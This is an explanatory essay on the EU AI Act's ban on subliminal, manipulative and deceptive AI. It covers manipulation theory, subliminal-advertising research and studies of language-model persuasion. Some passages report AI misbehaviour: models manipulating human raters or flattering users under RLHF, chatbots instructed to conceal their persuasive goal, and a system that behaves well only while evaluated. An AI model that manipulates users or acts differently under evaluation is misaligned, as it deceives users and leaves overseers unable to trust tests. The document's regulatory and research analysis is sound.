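# Bans on subliminal AI techniques and the evidence on how language models persuade

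## The question and the terms it turns on

A subliminal stimulus is a sound, image or text that appears too briefly or faintly for people to notice consciously. European rules on media advertising have long prohibited such stimuli. The European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, now prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to influence people in ways likely to cause significant harm. Some other jurisdictions have their own bans. Researchers have been measuring a different kind of influence, in which a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) changes people's minds by arguing for a position in ordinary conversation.

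The European Commission illustrates the ban on subliminal techniques with text that flashes up during a video, technically visible but too brief for the conscious mind to register. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, the Commission uses this example to link the ban to the older advertising rules. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a study of conversational persuasion, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and elite competitive debaters argue about British policy questions with paid survey participants. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds over each. The AI systems answered in under a second, with 294 words on average, and made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation.

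People can't evaluate a message flashed too briefly for them to see, but a chatbot's user reads every sentence and is free to dispute it, though perhaps not as fast as the sentences arrive. A ban shaped by flashed text arguably still applies to chatbots, because its wording also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* includes an example of a general-purpose chatbot that could fall under the ban. Whether the ban applies therefore depends largely on what counts as manipulation and which parts of a conversation the user can't see.

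### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), uses "persuasion" broadly to mean any influence that aims to change what someone believes or does, so both honest argument and trickery count. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses the word only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, which philosophers usually call rational persuasion. The difference matters because "AI is persuasive" is reassuring in the narrow sense but neutral at best in the broad one.

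Akbulut and colleagues count persuasion as rational only if the persuader both offers relevant facts and sound reasons and is open about the goal. A chatbot can meet one requirement and fail the other, for instance by citing accurate statistics while following an instruction never to reveal that it is trying to persuade the user.

Manipulation is influence that works by exploiting biases, emotions or vulnerabilities, or by deceiving, instead of by giving reasons. Deception is narrower and means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. Coercion works by force or threat, and the victim knows what is happening. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, substantially revised March 2026) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to choose X when she plans to choose Y. After failing to convince her with reasons, Irving might exaggerate the benefits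 of X, nag her, make her feel guilty, or make her doubt her own judgement. Most people would call all of these manipulative, yet they have little obvious in common. Some involve trickery, others involve pressure, and nagging involves no false statement.

True statements can manipulate too. A surgeon who reports a 90% survival rate will get more patients to agree to an operation than one who reports a 10% fatality rate, although the two figures are equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a similar worry about purely informational advertising, where the manipulation might lie in which accurate information the advertiser chooses to present.

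Philosophers disagree about what ties these cases together, and one of their disagreements matters for a ban that starts with subliminal techniques. In an influential account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue that manipulation is hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Their account explains why subliminal messages seem such clear cases of manipulation, why being manipulated feels like losing control of a decision, and how manipulation differs from coercion and rational persuasion, which happen in the open.

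Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues from counterexamples that manipulation need not be hidden. In one, a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York tells her again and again that her parents will be sick with fear, until she cancels the trip. She may know exactly what he is doing, but Klenk still counts it as manipulation. Defenders of the hidden-influence view reply that if the daughter sees through the guilt trip, either she cannot resist it and her father has coerced her, or she can resist it but gives in to a bad reason, and the decision is still her own.

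Klenk's other argument, which does not rely on intuitions about guilt trips, is that if manipulation must be successfully hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride stops being a manipulator when the buyer notices. Whether the salesman manipulated the buyer would then depend on the buyer's alertness, and the buyer would be partly to blame when the trick works. A government that accepted this view could also try to cure manipulation by educating the public and leave the manipulators alone.

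Klenk instead proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method for bringing that about without regard to whether it shows the person any reasons they may have for doing it. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk later replaced "careless" with "indifferent", because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care. The definition covers parents who steer small children and officials who design well-meant nudges, and it may include coercion. Klenk accepts this and treats manipulation as morally neutral and often permissible. Klenk's definition would cover far more conduct than any legislature wants to prohibit if it were used in law.

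The two accounts apply different tests to the fast-talking chatbot. On the hidden-influence view, much depends on whether users know that the system is trying to persuade them, and on whose behalf. Klenk's view depends instead on how the operator chose the claims. An operator who sends whichever reply seems likely to move opinion furthest would have sent it whether or not it contained a good reason, and so appears to manipulate even if every claim is true. A third family of accounts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia groups under trickery, treats influence as manipulative when it induces a false belief, an emotion that does not fit the situation, or attention to things that matter little for the choice. On those accounts, the main question is whether the chatbot is accurate and balanced. According to the encyclopedia, some philosophers doubt that any definition will cover every case.

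Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm, which is useful whichever account is right. Process harm is the wrong done to people when someone subverts their reasoning, whatever happens next. Outcome harm is the damage that follows if they act as a result. The AI Act's prohibition concerns serious outcome harm.

### Four things a persuader can hide

Covert influence is influence in which something is hidden, but the word does not specify what. At least four things can be out of sight:

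- The stimulus: text that flashes by in a video too quickly for anyone to read it.
- The speaker's nature: a chatbot that impersonates a person's friend, an example that the law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists from the Commission's guidelines.
- The purpose, including any sponsor: a shopping assistant that steers customers towards particular books without most of them noticing, as in the experiment behind *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026).
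- The method: a system that drafts a dozen replies and sends only the one that a prediction program rates most likely to change the reader's mind.

Hiding the stimulus differs from hiding the speaker or the purpose because people can't examine a message they never perceived. If they don't know who is speaking, or why, they can still examine each claim and look it up. But people who take a sales pitch for neutral advice may see no need to examine it closely. Klenk points out that misleading someone about one's aims is deception on a broad reading of the word, even if every statement is true.

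Revealing one of the four does not reveal the others. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, ran an experiment based on this distinction. They gave 1,500 British adults the same chatbot, instructed to argue for a policy with facts and evidence and to conceal that goal. One group saw no notice. Another saw a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated (identity disclosure). The third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the stance, the persuasive method and the order to hide the goal (intent disclosure). Because intent disclosure revealed purpose and method together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. The purpose was also not wholly hidden from any group, because the researchers presented the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

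Covert influence and manipulation overlap, but each can occur without the other. The father's guilt trip is manipulative, yet it hides none of the four. Klenk mentions a nurse who assists at an operation and affects the patient without the patient ever noticing, which nobody would call manipulation.

### How to read a persuasion experiment

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from one experimental design. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, participants first rated their agreement with a statement about British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or, as a control, ChatGPT-4o discussing a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations typically lasted six exchanges and about 14 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the same statement again. The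 persuasion effect is the difference, in percentage points, between the average final rating of participants who talked to a persuader and that of the control group.

If the persuaded group's average moves from 45 to 57 while the control group's moves from 45 to 47, the effect is 10 points rather than the full 12. People also change their answers for other reasons, such as having thought about the question in between, and the control group shows how much of the change would have happened anyway. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a gap between them at the end reflects the conversations rather than the kind of people who had them.

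A 10-point effect may mean that everybody moved a little or that a few people moved a long way. It does not mean that one person in ten switched sides. Simon compares a shift of about this size to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talking to the barman, and leaving lukewarm about beer while still preferring white wine. A point can also mean different things in different studies. When Hackenburg and colleagues tested charitable giving, they offered each participant a £1 bonus to keep or donate, so a percentage point was one extra penny donated per person.

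Control groups differ between studies, which affects how their numbers compare. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control participants cards with arguments selected to favour one side, so their effects measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's control group talked to the same persuasive chatbot as the other groups but without a notice, so its 12.6-point shift is a raw before-and-after change. The informative figures in their study are the differences between the groups.

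One thing researchers vary is the prompt, the written instructions a model receives before or during a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts for eight strategies and assigned them at random. One simply told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Others called for storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, or as many facts and as much evidence as possible.

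Post-training is further training of a finished language model to shape its behaviour. The 2025 team tried two forms aimed at persuasion. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, they trained models to imitate roughly 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. In the second, they trained a separate "reward model" on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a given reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This procedure leaves the persuading model unchanged, so the team could also apply it to commercial models whose inner workings they could not alter.

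Throughput is the rate at which a persuader produces text, such as 294 words in under a second or 54 words in a minute and a half. Information density is the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, whether or not they are true; researchers score accuracy separately. The 2025 team counted these claims with GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, and a sample of its counts correlated closely (0.87) with those of professional fact-checkers.

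## Subliminal stimuli: what they are and what they can do

Participants in the conversation experiments could read every sentence that persuaded them. In experiments on subliminal stimuli, participants must be unaware of seeing or hearing the stimulus, so the experimenter has to show both that it changed their behavior and that they did not notice it. The second has proved harder to show.

### Two thresholds of awareness

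Suppose a logo appears on a screen for a hundredth of a second and an experimenter asks the viewer what was there. If the viewer answers "nothing", the logo fell below the subjective threshold of awareness, which is based on viewers' own reports. The experimenter can then ask the viewer to guess whether it was logo A or logo B. If the viewer's guesses are no better than chance, the logo also fell below the objective threshold.

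These measures can disagree. *New methods, old questions* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) discusses an 1884 experiment in which Pierce and Jastrow asked people to compare pressures on their fingers. The participants reported no awareness of a difference, yet they told the pressures apart more often than chance would predict. This counts as unconscious perception under the subjective threshold but not under the objective threshold, which treats better-than-chance guesses as evidence of awareness.

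A critique by the psychologist Eriksen in 1960 pushed many researchers towards objective tests. "I saw nothing" may only mean "I'm not sure enough to say so", and a cautious person will give that answer more often than a bold one. Researchers therefore use a score called d′ (d-prime), which separates what people can tell apart from how readily they say yes:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

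The hit rate is how often the viewer reports a logo when there was one, and the false-alarm rate is how often they report one when there wasn't. The function z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Someone who reports a logo on 69% of trials with one and 31% of trials without one scores about 1. Someone who reports a logo equally often in both cases scores 0, however readily they say yes.

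A short display is often not enough to keep an image out of awareness, so experimenters also mask it by showing a meaningless pattern in the same spot just before or after. Muscarella, Brintazzoli and colleagues (2013), in *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos*, began each trial with a cross for 480 milliseconds, followed by random dots for 67, a brand logo for 17, a blank screen for 50 and more dots. Participants, who believed the flashes were meant to direct their attention, then decided whether a string of letters was a real word. Afterwards the team told them about the hidden pictures and had them sort similar flashes into logos and other images, with no time limit and guessing where necessary. The team called this condition "minimally conscious" and did not claim that nobody saw anything.

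Looser checks of awareness have produced misleading results. In 1983 Marcel reported that the meaning of unseen words affected participants, but he counted anyone below 60% accuracy as unaware, when blind guessing gives 50%. Cheesman and Merikle applied stricter criteria two years later and could not reproduce the finding. Strict tests also leave some doubt, because a few participants who noticed something can produce an effect in the group's average, and a score near zero does not prove zero awareness. In *Studying unconscious processing* (2025), Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, who come from a range of theoretical backgrounds, offer ten recommendations for better experiments and describe the scope of unconscious processing as still hotly debated. Phillips replied in *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science* that the disagreement would persist even if everyone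 adopted all ten, because it concerns the theory of consciousness.

### Popcorn and Coca-Cola

The public heard about subliminal messages from James Vicary, a market researcher who called a press conference on 12 September 1957 to launch the Subliminal Projection Company. According to The Straight Dope's *Does subliminal advertising work?*, Vicary described a six-week test in a New Jersey cinema that used a high-speed projector to flash messages at the audience. The messages were "Drink Coca Cola" and "Eat Popcorn". Vicary claimed that they had raised popcorn sales by 57.7% and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1%, as Bermeitinger, Goelz and colleagues recount in *The hidden persuaders break into the tired brain* (2009).

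Within months, 41% of Americans surveyed had heard of subliminal advertising, according to Vokey's *Subliminal Messages*. Some may already have been exposed to it. A television station had been experimenting with it on air for two months and two radio stations had tried a variation, according to *New Subliminal Era Slips In While Audience Not Looking*, a report from the same period in the trade magazine *Broadcasting*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, was "in dark", and lawmakers feared that politicians would use the technique.

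Nobody could reproduce Vicary's result. Five years later he admitted that the experiment had been "a gimmick", according to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, but the confession drew far less attention than his press conference had. People kept quoting the sales figures. In 1981 a representative of the American Association of Advertising Agencies repeated them at a federal hearing on alcohol labelling and advertising, adding that it must be easier to make people hungry than thirsty, according to a law review article by Schiller. As late as 2018 a scientific review, *Subliminal Priming*, said that Vicary's experiment had "revealed" the sales increases.

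### The broadcasting bans

Huestegge's *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?* reports that Vicary's fabricated results affected legislation in several states. In a public notice of 24 January 1974, the FCC called subliminal broadcasts in the United States contrary to the public interest because the broadcaster intends to deceive, whether or not the technique works. The federal regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Subliminal perception* (2025), only refers readers to that notice and a 1977 information bulletin. Bermeitinger and colleagues wrote in 2009 that subliminal advertising was still technically legal in the United States, although the FCC could revoke a station's licence. The United Kingdom and Australia had banned it outright. The press reported that a 2007 broadcast in Australia flashed brand logos for 40 milliseconds despite the ban.

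In Europe, the Television without Frontiers Directive of 1989 banned subliminal techniques in television advertising. Its successor, the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, keeps the ban in Article 9 and extends it to all commercial communications, including those in on-demand services. Neither ban depends on whether the technique worked or harmed anyone. The AI Act also uses the word "subliminal" but adds a condition of harm. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act describe subliminal stimuli as too brief or subtle for people to notice, and include sound and touch as well as images. That description fits the subjective threshold better than the objective one, because people can fail to notice a logo and still guess it correctly.

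### What the experiments found

Subliminal self-help tapes are a good test of subliminal influence because their buyers want them to work. National Academies' *Subliminal Self-Help* describes a confidence tape on which listeners hear only surf and gulls, though its brochure says the surf covers dozens of affirmations, each repeated hundreds of times in an hour. For *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (1991), Greenwald, Spangenberg and colleagues recruited 237 people who wanted a better memory or more self-esteem and had them use such tapes for a month, as the manufacturers recommended. The team swapped some of the labels, so a person who thought they had a memory tape might be listening to a self-esteem tape. Neither kind of tape did what its maker claimed. Everyone improved somewhat in both memory and self-esteem, which the team attributed to a placebo effect, and more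 than a third of the participants believed they had improved specifically in what the label named. The Skeptical Inquirer (1999) likewise concluded that backward messages in music and words hidden in pictures, such as "sex" airbrushed onto ice cubes, do not have the effects claimed for them.

*A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising* (Trappey, 1996) pooled 23 tests from nine articles, all of which measured some form of choice or preference between products. It expressed each result as d, the difference between the exposed and control groups in standard deviations (a different quantity from d′). The weighted average was close to zero, at 0.0045, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.07. Removing two tests that disagreed sharply with the rest raised the average to 0.117, which is still small, equivalent to increasing a success rate from 47% to 53%.

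Even 0.117 may overstate the effect, because both discarded tests had gone against the technique. The analysis also counts four tests from one article (425 people each) and ten from another (106 each) as separate evidence, although each article probably tested the same people repeatedly. The analysis excluded Vicary's cinema study because it lacked the statistics needed to calculate an effect.

Subliminal stimuli can affect some people even when the average effect is near zero. Strahan, Spencer and Zanna (2002), in *Subliminal priming and persuasion*, found that hidden stimuli related to thirst made an advertisement aimed at thirst more persuasive, but only to viewers who were already thirsty. Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006), in *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*, tested a brand name. During a visual detection task, the screen flashed "Lipton Ice" 25 times, for 23 milliseconds each time, or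 the meaningless "Npeic Tol" for the control group. Participants then chose between Lipton Ice and a mineral water. Thirstier participants were more likely to choose Lipton Ice, but only if they had been shown the brand name. In a follow-up, the team made half the participants thirsty with a salty sweet and found the same pattern.

Bermeitinger and colleagues noted that some people can detect a word in less than 23 milliseconds. Karremans and colleagues had also tested visibility on separate participants by asking them to report the word, and people can fail that test even if they saw part of it. Bermeitinger's 64 participants played a jumping game in two-minute blocks, during which the logo of an invented brand of glucose pills flashed 24 times for 10 milliseconds, each time followed by a mask. In the breaks, they could eat pills from two bowls, one marked with the flashed logo and the other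 with a different logo. Tired players ate more from the bowl with the flashed logo, while alert players ate equally from both. Players who were then asked 50 times to pick the flashed logo from the pair did no better overall than guessing, and excluding the few who did better left the result unchanged. But players rated their own tiredness, so something else about the tired players may explain the difference. The two products were also free and tasted much alike, which made the choice between them very easy to influence.

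The effect fades quickly. Smarandescu and Shimp (2015), in *Drink coca-cola, eat popcorn, and choose powerade*, found it among thirsty people choosing a drink in a simulated shop, but not when the choice came 15 minutes after the flash. Muscarella and colleagues note that most studies of unconscious stimuli find the influence disappears within a few hundred milliseconds. They detected an effect five seconds after a 17-millisecond logo, but people only recognised the brand's name about 26 milliseconds faster. A warning may also cancel the effect. The Psychologist describes an experiment with 173 students in which a brand name flashed for 17 milliseconds, and telling people about it beforehand protected them.

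It is uncertain how much of this will hold up. Huestegge tested 230 people with a drink brand and saw some signs of an effect, but found none in a second experiment with 146 people, all made as thirsty as possible. *Who does Red Bull give wings to?*, an online study of 140 people, found that those shown "Red Bull" reported more desire for the drink than those shown a scrambled version (3.41 against 2.57), but it could not control how long the words stayed on each participant's screen. An often-cited 1970 result was retracted after the researcher who reported it failed to reproduce it in 1989, according to the encyclopedia entry *Advertising, Subliminal*. In related work, psychologists once reported that words associated with old age made people walk more slowly, but independent studies with plans registered in advance have largely failed to reproduce such effects, according to Replication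 Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026).

The evidence supports, at most, the claim that subliminal stimuli can slightly push someone who is already thirsty or tired towards one of two similar products within minutes. A possible exception is *Motivating consumer behavior by subliminal conditioning in the absence of basic needs*, in which Veltkamp, Custers and Aarts paired hidden words about drinking with positive words to see whether this could motivate people who had no need to drink. Most of the conversation studies measure changes in political opinion, which none of these experiments tried to produce.

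### Text, video, sound and headsets

Masking depends on timing. An experimenter shows a logo for 10 milliseconds, for example, and then replaces it with a pattern. A language model's words stay in the chat window until the user scrolls away. People may skim an answer and not notice that it lists one product first or leaves out an awkward fact, but they have still seen the words, even if they missed the influence. An operator could program a chat window to flash a hidden word, though the Red Bull study shows that a web page gives little control over timing on other people's computers.

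Video leaves more room for subliminal stimuli. A screen that refreshes 60 times a second shows a single frame for about 17 milliseconds, the duration Muscarella and colleagues used, so a system that generates video could slip a logo into one frame. Chatbots are also gaining faces and voices. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, describes the celebrity chatbots with animated faces that Meta launched in 2023. A synthetic voice could carry faint words under music, but self-help tapes that did this didn't help people who used them for a month. Virtual reality headsets give the operator control of nearly everything the wearer sees, and some also track where the wearer is looking, which would help in placing an image where it will go unnoticed. Neurotechnology, meaning devices that record or stimulate brain activity, might bypass the eyes and ears, and the experiments on flashed logos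 and masked speech offer little guidance on its effects.

An AI system could also time subliminal messages to a user's state. If hidden brand names work only on thirsty people, an assistant that could detect when its user was thirsty would have an advantage over Vicary's projector. But the operator could just as well show that user an ordinary advertisement. In Muscarella's first experiment, visible logos sped up people's responses about as much as barely visible ones.

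## What the EU ban covers, condition by condition

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 5 prohibits several practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of face photos from the internet. The ban on subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques comes first, in Article 5(1)(a).

The article is binding law. Recital 29, one of the numbered explanations in the Act's preamble, isn't binding, but courts use recitals to interpret articles. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain the article phrase by phrase, with examples. They aren't binding either, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the article means.

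### From the 2021 proposal to the final text

The Commission's April 2021 proposal named only one kind of technique. It would have prohibited AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" to distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, physical or psychological harm. Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the Commission, gave the example of a toy that uses a voice assistant to manipulate a child into doing something dangerous, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU to ban unacceptable 'subliminal' AI systems* (2021). The example fits the wording badly because the child can hear what the toy says. It fits better with the proposal's ban on exploiting the vulnerabilities of groups such as the young, the elderly and people with disabilities, which Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence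 Act* (2021) lists separately.

Grady (2022), in *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*, argued that the fear of technology-enabled mind control was unfounded, that other laws already protected people, and that the proposed ban would hold back legitimate uses of AI. Experiments with hidden brand names had weak results, which gives some support to the claim about mind control. Some legal scholars thought the ban was too narrow, arguing that an AI system can find and exploit one person's weaknesses without any hidden stimulus.

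Several researchers also complained that it was unclear which technologies the term "subliminal technique" covered. Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2023), in *Regulating AI*, criticised the article's ambiguous terms and its failure to specify which manipulation techniques AI might use. They proposed their own definitions and listed three subliminal and five manipulative techniques from cognitive psychology and behavioural economics.

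The Council, which represents the national governments, still limited the ban to subliminal techniques in its December 2022 position. But it replaced "in order to" with "the objective to or the effect of", so an authority would no longer have to prove what a company intended. The European Parliament went further in June 2023, adding "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", extending the ban to the manipulation of groups, and replacing physical or psychological harm with "significant harm". The negotiators kept most of this wording in their provisional agreement, which Algolia's *Article 5* reproduces in an unofficial searchable copy.

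| | Proposal, April 2021 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Link to the distortion | The system uses the technique "in order to" distort behaviour | Distortion is the objective or the effect |
| Who is influenced | A person | A person or a group of persons |
| Meaning of distortion | Left open | People's ability to make an informed decision suffers so much that they decide as they otherwise would not have |
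| Harm | Physical or psychological | Significant |

The final text covers many more techniques than the proposal, which critics had found too narrow. Its conditions are also stricter in two ways, because the influence must impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and the harm must be significant. The Act defines none of the three kinds of technique, although critics had also asked for definitions.

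### Placing on the market, putting into service or use

Article 5(1)(a) applies to anyone who places a prohibited system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it. Placing on the market means supplying the system in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether or not customers pay. Online access counts, including through an API (an interface that lets other companies' software call the system). Putting into service means supplying a system for its first use, and includes systems an organisation builds for itself. The Act does not define "use", and the European Commission reads it broadly enough to include misuse that the system's maker could not have foreseen.

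The Act distinguishes between providers, who develop AI systems and market them under their own name, and deployers, who use the systems professionally. If a shop runs a sales assistant on another company's chatbot, the shop is a deployer and the chatbot company is a provider. Both can break the ban. The Act also covers a company based outside the EU if it places its system on the EU market or if the system's output is used in the EU.

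The Commission expects deployers of general-purpose chatbots not to bypass the provider's safeguards. It expects providers to take reasonable steps before release, such as safe design, technical safeguards, restrictions on use, and clear information for users. Providers should also exclude prohibited practices in their terms of use, but they can't rely on those terms alone if their chatbot is reasonably likely to manipulate people into significant harm.

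The Act excludes several activities, including those involving systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission applies this exclusion based on the system's purpose, not the type of organisation running it, so it can cover a private contractor doing intelligence work. A company that sells the same system for both national security and civilian purposes must comply with the Act.

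Research is also exempt. Developers may experiment with manipulative techniques before they release a product, and scientists may study how people respond to subliminal or deceptive stimuli generated by AI. The exemption for product development ends when a developer starts testing in real-world conditions, for which the Act has separate rules.

Private individuals have no obligations as deployers when they use AI for purely personal purposes. A fraudster can't rely on this, because the Commission does not regard criminal activity as purely personal. The Act also exempts many free and open-source systems, but not those that fall under a prohibition.

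### Subliminal techniques

An AI system meets the next condition if it uses at least one of the three kinds of technique. The European Commission considers a technique subliminal only if it can influence people who remain unaware of the influence, of how it works, or of its effect on their decisions, values or opinions. This covers more than stimuli that nobody can see, since someone could read every word of a message without knowing how it was influencing them.

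Recital 29 is closer to the traditional meaning. It describes subliminal components as sounds, images or video that people cannot perceive. Most of the Commission's examples are of that kind, including the text flashed during a video, speech masked by other sounds, pictures hidden inside other pictures, and physical sensations too slight to notice.

Two of its examples don't depend on an imperceptible stimulus, and both could arguably happen on an ordinary screen with nothing hidden on it. In "misdirection", an AI system draws people's attention to one thing so that they fail to notice another. In "temporal manipulation", it alters how users experience time, which makes them impatient or dependent. A court that preferred the recital's description might treat these two as manipulative techniques rather than subliminal ones, but the ban would still cover them.

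The Commission also considers devices that read or stimulate the brain. It imagines a game that players control with headgear that detects brain activity. The AI system might secretly train players' brains to reveal bank details or intimate information. The Commission says the ban covers only significantly harmful uses of this kind, not brain-computer interfaces in general. It applies the same limit to all its examples of subliminal techniques, so even a flashed message is lawful under Article 5(1)(a) unless the other conditions are met.

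### Purposefully manipulative techniques

The European Commission describes purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy and free choice. They typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's situation. Its examples include background audio or images that make users more anxious, and an AI system that uses personal data to write highly persuasive messages for each individual. In both examples, the influence goes far enough to create significant harm.

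According to Recital 29, the ban also covers manipulative techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's theory would exclude these cases because it requires manipulation to be hidden. In Klenk's example, a father makes his daughter feel guilty, and she knows he is doing it. On the Commission's reading, this would probably count as manipulation, although the Act would apply only if an AI system did the same.

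The Commission argues that an AI system can "purposefully" manipulate people even if nobody designed it to, because the article concerns techniques that the system itself deploys. A model might pick up manipulative techniques from its training data. It might also learn them through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people rate highly, because manipulating the raters can earn high ratings.

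The ban exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The boundary is hard to draw. A model that flatters users because its training rewarded flattery has learned a technique, but the provider may regard the flattery as an accidental side effect. Many cases could therefore depend on the provider's precautions.

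### Deceptive techniques

The European Commission understands deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in ways that undermine their free choice. The article's wording leaves unclear whether "purposefully" applies to deceptive techniques too, but the Commission treats them as a separate category and does not apply the word to them. It again includes systems that learn to deceive because deception helps them perform their training task, even if nobody intended it.

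One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to impersonate a friend or relative and scam the person who answers. The other is a system that recognises when people are evaluating it, stops its undesired behaviour, and resumes it afterwards. AI safety researchers worry about this because it would make tests unreliable. The Commission says the ban may apply if the system is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It's less clear whose decision this system distorts, or whether the deceived evaluators would count as the relevant victims.

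Other parts of the Act require companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI system and to label deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). The Commission regards such labels as reducing the risk of deception. But the ban may still apply to a labelled chatbot if it misleads people so badly that they can't make an informed decision and the remaining conditions are met.

Techniques can also work together. The Commission describes a feedback loop in which manipulation makes people less likely to question false information, and the false information then reinforces the effect.

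### Material distortion of behaviour

The ban covers a prohibited technique only if it also has the aim or effect of "materially" distorting the behaviour of a person or group. Under the Act, this means "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.

The European Commission says that the effect on people's autonomy must be substantial and that a minor influence does not qualify. It also says that to make an informed decision, people need to understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system may affect their behaviour. By that standard, users who do not know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them arguably lack some of the information they need, even if everything it tells them is true.

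The article refers to behaviour and decisions, whereas most persuasion experiments measure opinions. The Commission includes the forming of opinions and beliefs in its account of how a system can impair decision-making, but the article still requires people to make a decision, and the harm must come from what they do. A vote would be a decision, but a participant who moves ten points on a survey scale may never act on the new opinion.

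"Objective" and "effect" are alternatives, so a company can break the ban without meaning to distort anyone's behaviour. Recital 29 limits this somewhat, because it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour if the cause of the distortion lies outside the AI system and beyond the provider's or deployer's control.

The Commission draws on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an EU consumer law against misleading and aggressive selling, to interpret "distortion". Under that directive, an authority has to show only that a sales practice was likely to change what people bought, not that it did. If courts take the same approach to the AI Act, distortion would be much easier to prove, because authorities wouldn't have to find individual users and work out what each would otherwise have done.

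### Significant harm

The distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The victim can be the person the system influenced, another person or a group. For example, if a chatbot talked a user into attacking a neighbour, the neighbour's injury would count.

The Act doesn't define "significant". According to *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission interprets the word to cover physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Authorities should consider how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, as well as the context and any cumulative effects. Under Recital 29, too, harms can accumulate over time, which matters for a system that influences someone a little every day. The ban can apply even if neither the provider nor the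 deployer intended the harm.

There is no fixed sum above which a financial loss becomes significant. In its first annual review of the ban, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission concluded that systems intended to facilitate fraud may fall under Article 5 if the financial harm is significant, and said it would watch how national authorities interpret this requirement. A scam that takes €20 from each of a million people is a hard case, since each loss is small but the total is €20 million. The references to scale and to groups of persons suggest that it could qualify.

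### The causal link

The European Commission's guidelines set out four conditions and also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum argues in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that this link should count as a fifth condition.

The harm from a deepfake scam is easy to trace. A synthetic voice imitates a family member, and the victim believes it and loses money by transferring it. The European Commission uses a similar example in its annual review.

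Apps that generate fake nude images of real people can severely harm victims, but they don't meet this chain of conditions. In the annual review, the Commission concluded that neither Article 5(1)(a) nor (b) applied, because the apps do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. The person who uses the app knows what it does, and the person in the picture has made no decision. Legislators added a separate prohibition for these apps, which began to apply in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*.

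### What the Commission leaves outside

The European Commission regards lawful persuasion as outside the ban because it does not involve the same degree of coercion, manipulation or deception. According to Arthur Cox's summary, one example is personalised recommendations based on transparent algorithms. A persuader may appeal to emotions as long as it is open about what it is doing and gives accurate information that people can evaluate for themselves. This resembles the definition of rational persuasion that Akbulut and colleagues use but leaves more room for emotion.

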